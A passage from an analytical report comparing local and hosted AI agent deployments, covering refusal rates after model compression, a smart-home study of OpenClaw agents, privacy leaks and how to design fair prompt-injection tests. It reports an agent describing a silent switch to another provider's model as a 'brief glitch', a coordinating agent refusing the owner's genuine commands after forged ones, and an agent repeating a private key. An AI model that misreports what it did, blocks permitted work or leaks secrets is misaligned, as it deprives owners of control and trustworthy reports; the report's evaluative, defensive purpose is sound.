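| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9 | 8 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 9 | 9 |
| Granite-4.1-3B | 9 | 10 |
| All five | 39 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

After compression, no model's number of refusals changed by more than one, and the total rose. Phi-3.5-mini refused only two requests even before compression, although Huang and colleagues treat its low score as an example of the conflict between efficiency and security. Even a perfect score on ten requests is compatible with a model that would comply with 31% of similar requests, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate loss of safety. It also tests direct requests for harmful content, and a model could keep refusing those while becoming easier to hijack through an email.

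Careful quantisation seems to reduce performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. Meta compared versions of Muse Glimmer on 15 benchmarks and found an average accuracy of 75.7% at full precision, 75.6% for the version it chose for 32 gigabytes of memory, and 74.8% for the one it chose for 24. The comparison doesn't include attack success rates. A developer could measure these with little extra work by running the same injection test on every version, including the exact file that users will download.

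If an owner's machine lacks the memory to run a 30-billion-parameter model at full precision, the practical alternative to a compressed version is a smaller model. A useful test would compare the compressed model with a smaller one that also fits in memory. If the smaller model were easier to hijack, compression could improve the owner's security even though it slightly weakened the larger model.

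### Measurements in a smart home

In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a home in which three OpenClaw-based agents controlled lights, switches and other devices. One agent ran on a desktop computer, one on a phone and one on a mini PC. They exchanged messages over MQTT, a simple protocol common in smart homes that relays messages through a central program called a broker. The researchers call this a local deployment, but it was mixed, because the agents ran on local devices and used hosted models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2).

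| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Data sent outside the home during 280 MQTT operations | 0 bytes |
| Data sent in ten calls to a hosted model | 64,981 bytes |
| Types of forged, incomplete or replayed message that the broker accepted | 4 of 4 |
| Average time from a command to a confirmed change in a device | 117 milliseconds |
| Time without contact after the phone lost Wi-Fi | 35.7 seconds |

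The figure of zero covers only messages between the agents and the household devices. The agents' model calls still went over the internet, so some data left the home. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the two data figures came from workloads that did not match, so the comparison shows the direction of the difference but not its size.

The researchers also showed that data can change destination without the owner knowing. They sent the phone's agent 109 kilobytes of sensor data, more than its model could handle, so the harness switched to a model from Anthropic. The agent mentioned only a "brief glitch". The messages between the agents looked normal, and the researchers detected the switch by monitoring the network for requests to Anthropic's address. The paper describes the phone's original model as local in this test but elsewhere lists it as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the data may have moved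 from one outside company to another rather than leaving the home for the first time. Either way, an owner who had agreed to only one destination would want to know. A setting could block the fallback, or at least record it so that the owner can find out.

The forged messages showed that any program with access to the broker could send a command under another agent's name or repeat an old one. All 100 ordinary commands that the researchers checked had complete records of their senders and times, but these records don't prove who sent a command if an attacker can enter any name. The agents' location did not cause this problem. Cryptographic signatures, replay protection and limits on who may send each kind of message would fix it in a local or a hosted system.

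After these tests, the coordinating agent started refusing the owner's genuine commands on the same channel until a person confirmed them through Telegram. An attacker could therefore disable the system by sending obvious forgeries. An ASR for stolen data or harmful actions would not include this loss of availability.

The other two measurements concern monitoring. A door lock takes about half a second to move, so a safety program that detected a forged command within 117 milliseconds might still stop it, but a person could not react in time. When the phone lost its connection, nobody could monitor its agent or receive its logs for 35.7 seconds. Network recovery accounted for nearly all of that time, since the message system alone reconnected in about 9 milliseconds. The phone's backup connection was a USB link meant for developers, so a phone that switched to mobile data would probably have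 a shorter gap.

Zhan and colleagues deliberately left out prompt injection and jailbreaks, so their experiments can't establish their conclusion that the choice of architecture affects security more than any protection in the model or prompt. The experiments do show that an evaluator of a local agent should test the network and the message system as well as the model.

### The privacy argument

The case for local deployment is that the provider never receives the data, so it can't lose or misuse it. Huang and colleagues note that this matters especially for organisations subject to privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR or the American health-data law HIPAA. A fault at a provider can affect many people at once. For example, Moia and colleagues cite a flaw in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. A clinic that ran both the harness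 and the model on its own computers would avoid the risk of a provider exposing its data in this way.

The clinic would also take on the provider's work of installing patches, limiting who can reach the agent, protecting its keys, checking new skills and reading the logs. A breach at the provider would no longer expose the clinic's data. But one computer might hold the patient files, the mail password, the agent's memory and a browser already logged in to several services, and an attacker who got into it might reach all of them.

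Local storage also does not stop the agent from disclosing information, and an email that reveals too much does the same harm wherever the model runs. In some of Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw repeated a private login key in full in its reply. If the owner was using Telegram, the key would be stored in the chat history on Telegram's servers. On PrivacyLens, another test of appropriate disclosure, Muse Glimmer leaked private information in 49.2% of cases at its high reasoning level and in 59.6% at both its lowest and highest levels.

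Running a local harness with a hosted model has a limited privacy benefit, because much of the text still goes to the provider. The owner also has to manage the credentials and maintain the harness. The main advantage is control, since the owner can choose the tools, inspect the harness and decide which files the agent may open. An owner who doesn't use that control gains little from the extra work.

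Running everything locally therefore makes most sense for people who mainly worry about the provider and can keep a computer secure. For someone who rarely installs updates, a well-run hosted service may well be safer, if they connect only the accounts it needs.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To find out whether location affects security, an evaluator could run the same version of OpenClaw in identical containers on a laptop and on a rented server. Both copies would use the same backbone model, at the same precision and reasoning level, with the same prompts, tools, permissions, memory and fake credentials. They would face the same attacks and ordinary tasks, and if the attacks were adaptive, the attacker would get the same number of attempts against each copy. The evaluator would record file changes and network traffic in both places, so that an attack was equally likely to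 be noticed in either.

A second experiment would keep the harness in place and run the same open weights on the owner's machine and on a provider's servers. The evaluator would need to test with the provider's extra filters off and again with them on, to avoid mistaking the filters' effect for an effect of running the model remotely.

With so much held fixed, the two ASRs for injected text would probably be almost the same. The deployments would be more likely to differ in what a successful attack could reach, so the evaluator should also count exposed credentials, accessible machines and other people's data. Measuring how long it takes to notice an attack and install a patch would require real owners and a real provider, because those times depend on who maintains each deployment, which a test with identical containers leaves out.

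Buyers need a different kind of test because they choose complete products with default settings. The test should keep a provider's filters and automatic updates, since these are part of what buyers pay for. It could fairly show that one product is safer than another, but a conclusion about hosted products in general would require testing many more than three hosted and three local products.

It would also need about 330 independent cases for each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ASRs of 25% and 35%. Wang and colleagues used 205. Testing a hosted product properly would require the provider's permission and access to its logs, which IBM's testers had but most outside researchers don't.
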